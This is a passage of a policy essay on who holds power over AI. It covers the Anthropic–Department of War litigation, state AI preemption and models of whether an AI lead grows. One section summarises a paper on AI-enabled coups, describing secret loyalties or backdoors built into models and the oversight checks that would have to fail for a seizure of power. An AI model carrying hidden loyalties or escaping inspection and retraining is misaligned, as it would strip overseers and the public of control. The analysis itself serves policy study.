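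The statute in Washington is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's motive. In a petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic objects that this reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The objection has some force, because nearly every manufacturer designs its products not to do certain things.

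The difference between the statutes explains much of the courts' disagreement, but not all of it. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and the Washington majority rejected that claim. The two courts also described Anthropic's influence over Claude differently. Lin regarded the two limits as purely contractual, whereas the majority focused on restrictions trained into the model. A trained refusal can stop a task immediately, which is much closer to the veto Hegseth feared than a contractual limit that takes effect only if somebody finds out about a breach and objects.

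Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

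### Who won, and when

An observer who used Dahl's test and took the latest decision as the result would have changed the verdict four times in seven months. The verdict also depends on which issue the observer considers. Neither side prevailed on the original issue, the terms of use, because Anthropic never accepted "all lawful uses" and the Department never accepted the two limits in a new contract. The Department has prevailed on who chooses the military's suppliers, and even Lin agreed that it was free to choose. Anthropic won in August on whether the government may order contractors to cut all ties with a company.

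The Department looks stronger by Bachrach and Baratz's test. On 9 January, before the dispute became a public fight, Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this standard clause never gets to discuss limits of its own. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate. If the next developer privately decides not to ask for a limit, the Department will have won again without a visible dispute. An investigator could look for this by comparing how many suppliers proposed limits before and after February 2026.

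But Anthropic also made far more people aware that a contract may determine whether the military can use an AI model for domestic surveillance. The Washington case drew briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. This greater awareness would remain a partial success for Anthropic even if it lost every appeal.

It is too early to apply Lukes's test. The Department would win if engineers and voters came to think that a supplier should not limit lawful uses. Hegseth argued for something like this in his January memorandum, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic would win if officers came to regard it as unprofessional to let a language model decide whom to kill. The Pentagon spokesman's disclaimer might be a sign that many already do, or he might only have meant to calm the public.

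### The fight over state AI laws

Congress can preempt state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them on the same subject. Technology companies want it to do this for AI so that they can follow one set of rules instead of fifty. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

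The companies' side lost the first open vote on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration then tried other ways to limit state laws. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as already overridden. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures was a statute, and that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) disputes the administration's power to override state law without one.

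Votes and court rulings are an incomplete record of who wins, as Colorado shows. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law that, according to EPIC, removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the reason, but the law's opponents got much of what they wanted without winning a case. They were less successful in Connecticut, where the governor signed a broad AI law the same month, although the trade group had asked him to veto it.

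Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft of a compromise by two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting on developers of the largest models. States could still regulate companies that deploy AI, protect children, and decide what their own agencies buy. So even if the July bill passed unchanged, states would keep much of their authority.

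In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. On the 19th, Trahan published an outline that would change the bill to override only state laws weaker than its own. Suppose the federal law required companies to report a serious incident within 15 days. Under the July version, a state could not impose a new three-day deadline. Under Trahan's, it could, but the federal law would override a 30-day deadline. Somebody would have to decide which rule was more protective in harder cases, such as a state deadline that was shorter but applied to fewer incidents. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

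Each side has therefore won something, but none of it is secure, because whoever loses in one place can nearly always try another. The next President can withdraw this one's orders to agencies. If a judge strikes down a state law, the state can pass another. Congress can override them all, but an election can change its position. Governors of both parties have asked Congress to preserve the states' authority, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

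A reversible win can still have permanent effects. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The states would get their authority back at the end, but by then companies might have built and released several generations of models without the rules the states would have imposed.

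### When nobody else has to cooperate

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research group Forethought, describes how a win could become final. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of all these people, a small group that controlled the systems would no longer need anyone's consent. The AI would be doing what the group wanted, so this danger differs from loss of control to AI.

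The three authors identify several ways this could happen. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company might build a secret loyalty into its models, which the government would then install in its armed forces. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into other systems. The authors recommend that developers and governments prohibit AI systems from helping with coups, test them for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable ones among several institutions.

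Both sides in the Anthropic dispute expressed a version of this fear. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Secret loyalty of this kind is a reasonable worry with any supplier, although Lin found nothing to show that Anthropic was riskier than others. Amodei had warned in January that AI could make totalitarian rule possible and called for firm limits on its use even in democracies. An army of machines that obeyed every order would have no soldiers to refuse illegal ones. Limiting AI to "all lawful uses" formally excludes a coup, but somebody has to judge whether an order is lawful, and machines trained only to obey would leave that judgment to whoever gave the order.

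One safeguard would be to train military AI to refuse certain orders. Under Katsas's reading of the statute, a supplier that did this on its own initiative might risk exclusion. The Department could ask for such refusals itself, but a later secretary could then ask for their removal. The safeguard would be more secure if Congress or a court also had to approve any change to it.

For a seizure of power to be final, a long list of checks would have to fail:

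- Soldiers, police and officials could no longer stop it by refusing to take part.
- The economy could run without workers who might strike.
- Courts and legislatures could not enforce their decisions, and elections could not remove the rulers.
- No other company or branch of government had AI good enough to resist.
- Nobody outside the group could examine or retrain its AI systems.
- No foreign state was able and willing to intervene.

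The first two require AI and robots that can replace people in most jobs, but ordinary politics can weaken several of the others much sooner. All of them were still operating in the United States in 2026. Federal agencies complied with Lin's order for five months while they fought it in court, and voters replaced the majority in both houses of Congress.

### Veto, inspection, exit and reversal

Short of that extreme, we can judge who has the final say over a use of AI by asking whether others can veto the use before it happens, inspect it, leave the arrangement without losing more than they can bear, or reverse the decision later. The Department and Anthropic compare as follows.

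| Power | Department of War | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Can reject a supplier's terms and exclude its products | Can refuse to sell, or train a model to decline some tasks |
| Inspection | Tests each new model before using it | Cannot see how the Department uses Claude |
| Exit | Can turn to other suppliers, and allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude | Can give up the work, but estimated that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 |
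| Reversal | Can withdraw the designation | Needs a court, Congress or a change of policy |

The Department has the advantage in every row except perhaps the first. Anthropic is weakest on inspection. If the Department had accepted Anthropic's two limits, the company would have had no way to check whether anyone was breaking them. Its veto would have depended on the Department's honesty or on a leak. A developer that wants real authority over military use therefore needs an inspector both sides trust, such as a court or a congressional committee with access to classified records, more than it needs stronger contract language.

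The public is in a weaker position than either Anthropic or the Department. Americans whose messages an AI system might search cannot leave the arrangement as a supplier or customer can, and they may never learn that their messages were searched. They can reverse the decision only through elections and the courts, and only if someone tells them about it. In this case they found out because Anthropic objected publicly, and they know the Department's reasons in some detail because the company sued.

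The Department could fairly claim to have won the final say over military AI if every major supplier accepted "all lawful uses" for ten years, under presidents of both parties, and neither Congress nor the courts imposed the limits. Its opponents could claim to have won if a law prohibited the two uses, an independent inspector could check compliance, and the law also lasted ten years. Neither side had met its standard by the end of November 2026.

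## Whether an early lead grows or fades

Past leads in technology have usually faded. Tobias Sytsma of RAND, in the newsletter essay *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites Britain's machinery, which other countries copied despite British efforts to stop them, and America's semiconductors. Graylin adds that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. A follower can learn from the leader's successes without repeating its failures. If AI follows this pattern, a claim to have won by having the best models will stop being true fairly soon.

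The opposing view is that a lead in AI could help the leader get further ahead. The leader could use its AI to build better AI, learn from having more users, and spend the income on more chips. Both sets of forces are plausible, so the dispute is about which is stronger.

### A temporary lead and a decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), the longer report behind the essay, models this dispute mathematically. Two blocs of countries compete, and one starts ahead. Three gaps between them can grow or shrink: technology (how good each bloc's AI is), deployment (how much of its economy uses AI) and hardware (how much AI its chips, data centers and energy can run).

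Each gap affects the others. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Better AI and wider use both raise income, some of which pays for more hardware, and more hardware allows still wider use. Better AI may also speed up AI research directly. Meanwhile, the follower copies and invests, and the leader's own market fills up, both of which tend to narrow the lead.

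Sytsma calls an initial, time-limited lead a first-mover advantage. A decisive economic advantage, or DEA, is a state of competition in which these feedbacks widen the lead until the follower cannot feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. The two differ in the strength of the feedbacks rather than the size of the lead, so a large lead will fade if the feedbacks are weak and a tiny one will grow if they are strong enough. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, a DEA concerns income and does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone.

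### The simplest case

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. Only two gaps then matter, the technology gap x and the deployment gap z. Both are logarithms of the ratio between leader and follower, so zero means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. They change each year as follows:

Change in x = a·x + b·z

Change in z = c·x + d·z

The numbers a and d are the rates at which each gap would grow or, if negative, shrink by itself. If a is −0.14, copying would halve the technology gap in about five years. The number b measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and c measures how strongly better technology widens use. Both gaps eventually close only if a + d is negative and a·d − b·c is positive. When a and d are both negative, the second condition means that the product of the two fading rates must exceed the product of the two feedbacks.

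Take a = −0.14 and d = −0.20, and start both gaps at 1.

| b | c | Technology gap after 20 years | Deployment gap after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.04 | 1.75 |

With both feedbacks at 0.10, the lead fades, but its slowest-fading part takes about 11 years to halve. With both at 0.20, the lead doubles about every 21 years. The lead switches from fading to growing when both are about 0.17.

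A lead fades if only one of the two feedbacks operates, however strong that feedback is. If wider use improves the technology but better technology doesn't widen use, the deployment gap closes and the technology gap eventually closes too. In the second row of the table, the technology gap widens slightly for about a year and a half before it starts to close, so a growing lead may still be temporary.

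The sign of *a* matters more than anything else in this version of the model. The result changes if AI speeds up its own development enough to make *a* positive. Since *d* is negative, *a·d* is then negative too, and the gaps grow whatever the values of *b* and *c*. They may grow very slowly. With *a* = 0.01 and no other feedback, the technology gap would take about 70 years to double.

### When hardware runs short

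Sytsma shows that a shortage of chips or power can protect the leader, even though it limits how far the leader can deploy its AI. If the leader spends enough of its extra income on hardware, the poorer follower cannot match the spending and falls further behind.

If investment adjusts quickly, the lead grows when b·m is greater than a·(h + m), where h is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself and m is the strength of the link from income to hardware. If the technology and hardware gaps each fade at 0.20 a year (a = h = −0.20), the result depends heavily on how much the bloc invests. In Sytsma's calibration, spending 10 percent of national output on AI infrastructure gives m = 0.10, and the lead grows if b is above 0.2. Spending 0.3 percent gives m = 0.003, and b would have to exceed 13. The highest value of b that Sytsma considers is 1, at which the bloc would need to spend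 more than about 3 percent of its output for the lead to grow.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 sets of values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. Sytsma counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If their incomes started out equal, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to get there.

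| Head start | Reached 100-fold gap, fast investment | Reached 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In about a fifth of the runs, the feedbacks were too weak to sustain the lead, and this share hardly depended on the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly made a growing lead reach an extreme size sooner. The remaining runs were technically diverging but had not reached the 100-fold gap. The leader in these runs was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years, so calling them all decisive seems an exaggeration.

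Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive value of *a*, meaning that AI was improving itself. Another 80 depended on reinvesting income in hardware. Only two depended purely on the feedback between technology and use, because growing use normally ran into a hardware shortage. The newsletter essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* reports that the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years without it, although some runs took only three years.

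### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower obstructs the leader's research and hardware supply. In "ecosystem containment", it limits the spread of the leader's AI to other markets. The percentages show how many of the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap no longer did so by year 20.

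| Response | Strength | Prevented, self-improving AI | Prevented, no self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving AI and 6.9 years without it. With self-improving AI, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if the follower began early, and far fewer if the follower waited.

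Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength. This conclusion fits the runs with self-improving AI better than the runs without it. Without self-improvement, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and increasing its strength at a five-fold gap raised the success rate from 30 to 93 percent. These percentages come from only about 80 runs.

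In these tests, the follower restricts the leader, whereas with chip controls the United States leads in chips and restricts a country that is behind. The closer parallel in the present contest would be China withholding rare earths from the United States.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

About half the sets of values Sytsma tried led to a 100-fold gap, but different ranges would have given a different share. The results therefore don't imply a 50 percent chance that somebody will gain a decisive economic advantage.

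The range for *a* matters most. Sytsma drew values of *a* evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62 percent of the draws (2,500 of 4,000) started from the assumption that AI improves itself enough to widen the lead. About 78 percent of these reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. If only a tenth of the draws had started from that assumption and these two rates had stayed the same, the overall share reaching a 100-fold gap would have been about 13 percent.

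The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a chain of estimates. Progress in AI software has recently been equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, which adds 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 to the annual rate. Half of the extra progress would affect the technology gap, and a quarter of that would stay with the leader instead of reaching the follower, which gives about 0.53. The one-quarter figure is a guess, and the whole dispute about imitation is over its size.

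Sytsma drew b and c from between 0 and 1 because nobody has measured them. The value of 0.20 that made the lead grow in the simple example is near the bottom of that range. Sytsma also drew the two independently, though a country that learned quickly from using AI might well find it easier to copy other people's.

### The assumptions behind the model

The boldest assumption is that AI can replace human workers in every task. A shortage of workers would then never limit an economy, because it could run more AI instead. Today many jobs combine work that AI does well with work it can't do, so adding more AI has a limited effect until people do the rest.

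Sytsma derives a version of the model in which AI replaces people only imperfectly, though the simulations don't use it. If AI supplies a quarter of an economy's effective labor, 10 percent more AI adds only about 2.5 percent to the total. The feedbacks that depend on use are weaker while people do much of the work, and they strengthen as AI takes over. A decisive economic advantage is still possible in this version, but its timing would probably change.

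Other simplifications make divergence look more likely. The model assumes that catching up never gets easier as the gap widens, although a country that is far behind usually has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that adding this effect would turn many endlessly growing gaps into very large but stable ones. The model also leaves out trade, alliances and the possibility that someone loses control of the AI.

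One omission works in the opposite direction. In the model, hardware affects technology only by allowing wider use, so a bloc with more chips cannot run more research experiments. Anthropic and many others think experiments are one of the main reasons for having chips. Including them would give the richer bloc another way to extend its lead.

The leader also starts ahead, or at least level, in all three gaps, but in practice the United States might lead in models while China leads in use. In the simple example with b = c = 0.20, suppose one country is as far ahead in technology as it is behind in deployment. The two leads nearly cancel out, and after 20 years that country has only a slight advantage in both. If the fading rates a and d were swapped, the other country would have the slight advantage. So when each country leads in something different, strong feedback can take a very long time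 to produce a winner.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a country could grow so much that it wouldn't need to obstruct anyone. When all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Davidson thinks growth would then get faster as an economy got bigger, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

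Suppose one bloc produces 60 units a year and the rest of the world 40, and that each one's percentage growth rate is proportional to its output, starting at 6 percent and 4 percent. After 15 years the larger bloc produces 600 units and the rest of the world 100. A year later they produce 1,500 and about 111. The formula soon gives infinite output, so it must break down at some point, but by year 16 the larger bloc already has 93 percent of the total.

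The starting share matters because countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone had the same AI, the rest of the world could trade among itself and outgrow it. To avoid this, a bloc needs more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already have. Davidson thinks the United States might reach about 70 percent alone if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain.

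No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips especially depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson replies that a leader with over half of world output could survive a break in trade. If everyone's output fell by two thirds, the leader would still have the larger share, and knowing this would help it negotiate. It might also gradually separate its economy from those of other countries.

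The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that others would copy the technology. An American AI company could earn a lot by showing German workers how to build robots, but the factories and robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid many profitable sales, probably against the wishes of American companies and voters. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely form of this effort is that America and its allies extend their export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

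In a discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that copying would become much harder once AI did the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a company staffed by AI. This is a good argument about research secrets, but it's much weaker for products, because a buyer can take a robot apart and study it.

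Even a country that had outgrown the others might eventually reach the limits of technology and see them catch up. Davidson suggests that it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. He isn't sure that a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of those resources. If it couldn't, competition for space would preserve the leader's share without increasing it.

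### Evidence that followers catch up

Laboratories can currently imitate leading models well. Graylin reports that the models Chinese laboratories released around the lunar new year in 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. He also says that small versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which can run on a phone, perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computation on a question. Davidson thinks this graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce.

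People disagree about how much of China's progress in AI comes from copying. Graylin doubts that distillation explains most of it, since researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. That shows China has the people to make its own discoveries, but not that they made these ones unaided. ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be about twice as far behind without America to follow suggests that copying and independent research both matter. Either would make a lead fade. A leader can hinder distillation by keeping its best models private, but that wouldn't stop Chinese researchers from having the same ideas themselves.

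A company's lead can disappear even sooner than a country's. Graylin cites benchmarks on which OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The United States lost nothing, since both companies are American.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, the newsletter essay, argues that evidence of rivals catching up in model quality doesn't settle whether an early lead will fade. In January 2025 DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, which narrowed the technology gap, but American companies still had far more data centers. If a decisive advantage came from reinvesting income in hardware, it could grow even if everyone had equally good models.

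### Evidence that AI improves itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most careful attempt to judge whether AI's contribution to its own development can sustain itself. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" when stating results, because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others for full automation. They ask instead whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same.

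Automating all AI research would not guarantee that an early lead grows. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion. But if each discovery makes the next one harder to find, automated researchers could slow down just as human ones do.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Existing estimates suggest that algorithms must become about 15 percent more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. If each point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive, researchers find the efficiency gains needed for the next point faster, and progress keeps accelerating. They estimate that each point has raised research productivity by around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, but say that this effect has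 been growing.

At 9 percent, each round of improvement would lead to another about 0.6 times as large. This feedback would be substantial, bringing the total long-run effect of a given boost to research to about 2.5 times its direct effect, but it would die away because each round would be smaller than the last.

Below the threshold, progress slows as a developer advances, so a follower with the same staff and chips would narrow the gap even without copying. Above it, the leader speeds up first and pulls away unless others copy quickly enough.

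The 9 percent figure is very uncertain because it comes mostly from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a METR note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An early lead could stop growing if progress is limited by the research that only people can do, or by the supply of data or chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for the final training of its models. Even a thousand brilliant AI researchers would get little done while waiting for chips. AI may also help only with tasks that have a natural ceiling. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer can at most double its speed.

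An acceleration could also be real but narrow. AI might get much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much more useful to a hospital or a factory. A leader could then widen its lead on research benchmarks while its economy grew no faster than its rival's.

### What the laboratories report

The laboratories' own figures show how quickly their work is changing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people first wrote all the code, then chatbots supplied snippets, and then agents wrote whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article, reports from the company's measurements that Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding agent, and that code per person has risen eightfold. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost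 nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes.

None of these figures measures progress in research. An engineer who merges eight times as much code hasn't necessarily made eight times as many discoveries, and some of the code may be longer than necessary. Staff estimates of the effect on productivity are lower, at 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers and roughly 4 times in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview.

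METR has also tested AI agents on a real research problem. In a public contest, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made the process 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a human contributor needs about 16 hours, worth about $2,500, to gain each further one percent in speed. METR gave six AI models the highly optimized code of March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The test is hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but a developer at the frontier is in the same position, so the result is a useful check on the laboratories' figures.

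The laboratories can, however, use their own models before releasing them, an advantage that an outside test can miss. Willison guesses that spending at OpenAI jumped in late July because employees had gained access to the model the company later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, its researchers were working with a better model than any rival could buy or distill. The better that model was at research, the more they gained from the weeks before its release.

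### Use, income and hardware

There is much less evidence that use or income makes a lead grow. Developers say they learn from their users, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much. The link from AI to national income is still weak. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

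American companies are spending roughly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, between 2 and 3 percent of American output. That is close to the level at which the hardware feedback could become strong in Sytsma's model. But the feedback in the model depends on income that AI has already earned, while most of the laboratories' money comes from investors hoping for future profits. Investors can pay for the same chips for a while, but they can stop if the income doesn't come.

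China may have the better chance of gaining from using AI and building the infrastructure for it. Graylin notes that China accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Neither automatically gives it an advantage in AI, but both would help it put AI into factories and build data centers quickly.

### Telling growth from fading

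A widening gap doesn't prove that a lead is self-reinforcing. In Sytsma's examples, leads that will vanish and leads that will explode follow the same path while the head start lasts. New export controls, for instance, might widen the gap between two countries for a few years without starting any feedback.

Suppose an American model is 4 points ahead on the Epoch index and 5 points ahead a year later. If an outside advantage adds one point a year, the gap will be 6 points after two years and 7 after three. If feedback widens the gap by a quarter each year, it will be 6.25 points and then about 7.8. These projections differ by less than the ordinary variation between one model release and the next, so it could take several years to tell them apart. A gap measured in months would be even less informative, since it can shrink while the gap in capability grows, as with Kokotajlo's two cars.

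It would be quicker to measure the feedbacks themselves.

| What to observe | If the lead is fading | If the lead is growing |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research productivity from one more index point | Stays well below 15 percent | Rises above 15 percent and stays there |
| Time a follower takes to match a model that the leader keeps private | About the same as for a public model, or shorter | Much longer, and increasing |
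| Improvement from having more users, with equal computing power | Small | Large, and hard for others to copy |
| Source of money for new chips | Mostly investors, with the follower's spending catching up | Mostly AI income, with the leader's spending pulling away |

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits the middle column better, because followers have kept up and the estimated gain in research productivity is below the 15 percent threshold. The strongest reason for doubt is that this gain has been rising. Waiting until it has clearly passed the threshold might leave a follower very little time to respond, since in Sytsma's model intervention is least effective against self-improving AI.

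The laboratories could reduce the uncertainty fairly cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much the laboratories spend running AI for their own research, and ask them to publish it. A laboratory could get a better measure by randomly giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing how much each group discovers. Repeating the experiment with every new model would show whether the gain was still rising.

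## Whether a lead in AI turns into power

A country could lead in AI for decades and gain little from it. To gain wealth, military strength or influence, it has to use its better AI for something that matters in a contest with its rivals. This step is called conversion, and people who measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months often assume it will happen.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn argues that governments should use AI as a means to larger victories, such as economic or military ones, and that neither building nor deploying it is a sufficient goal. He says AI must first give its owner a specific competitive advantage, and policymakers then need a theory of victory for turning that advantage into success.

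### From better AI to a result

Suppose an air force takes ten hours to plan a wave of strikes and another six to arm and fuel its aircraft. AI cuts the planning to ten minutes, so the whole cycle falls from 16 hours to 6 hours 10 minutes. A rival with worse AI needs half an hour to plan, and its cycle takes 6 hours 30 minutes. The first air force plans three times as fast as its rival but can fly only about 5 percent more waves. To do much better, it would have to arm and fuel its aircraft faster.

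Bottlenecks of this kind are one reason Lohn expects AI to give only a limited number of decisive advantages. He also points to limits unrelated to AI, such as a shortage of aircraft, and to countermeasures by the adversary, which might disperse its forces. He adds that one side's lead in AI may be too small and too brief to decide much. Even a large advantage can fail to bring victory. If the first air force did fly many more strikes, it would still need a reason to think they would make the enemy give up, and Douhet's theory that bombing breaks a people's morale has a poor record.

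Lohn thinks an AI advantage may be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive, depending on the application. He illustrates this with examples from game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance. In trading, a tiny edge can be decisive, because a firm whose order arrives a microsecond before a competitor's can get the whole trade. In noughts and crosses, a supercomputer cannot beat a careful child, because correct play by both sides always leads to a draw. Chess falls between these cases. The best programs beat any human, but most of their games against each other from the normal starting position are draws.

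More ability can also hurt the side that has it. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver is famous for quick reflexes and good judgment, the other can keep going and rely on that driver to swerve. The value of a lead therefore depends on the kind of contest as well as the size of the lead. Finding a flaw in a bank's software before the bank repairs it is rather like the trade, while a crisis between nuclear powers may be more like chicken.

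Lohn's theories of victory include dominance, denial and cooperation. Dominance means that a stronger competitor can enforce its will on a weaker one. He considers this the main American approach to AI, among companies as well as between states. Washington has also favored denial, through export controls and protection of intellectual property. In cooperation, competitors look for gains everyone can share, perhaps by spreading the supply chain across partners.

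These theories require very different things from AI. Denial can work for a country with no lead if it controls something its rival needs. Cooperation depends on partners believing they will get their share. Dominance requires an advantage so large that the rival cannot respond effectively. A government that pursues dominance with a smaller advantage, even a substantial one, may alarm its rivals without being able to control them.

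### How AGI might change the balance

The case for expecting AI to bring a great deal of power is strongest for AGI. According to RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025), AGI could reshape the global balance of power or produce "wonder weapons" able to overwhelm intelligence systems, information ecosystems and cyber defenses. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how it would affect the United States and China.

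CNAS concludes that building AGI would not automatically bring either country geopolitical dominance. The country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a reasonable cost compared with the alternatives. For example, if an AGI needs $400,000 a year in computing to do an intelligence analyst's work, a government that can hire an analyst for $200,000 has little reason to buy it. If the cost falls to $20,000, the government can get ten times as much analysis for the price of one analyst, as long as it has enough material worth analyzing.

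CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power. The most familiar is faster economic growth and greater productive capacity. If AGI added two percentage points to a country's annual growth for ten years, its economy would end up about 22 percent larger than otherwise. Its military budget would also be about 22 percent larger if defense kept the same share of the economy, a large gain but far from enough for dominance.

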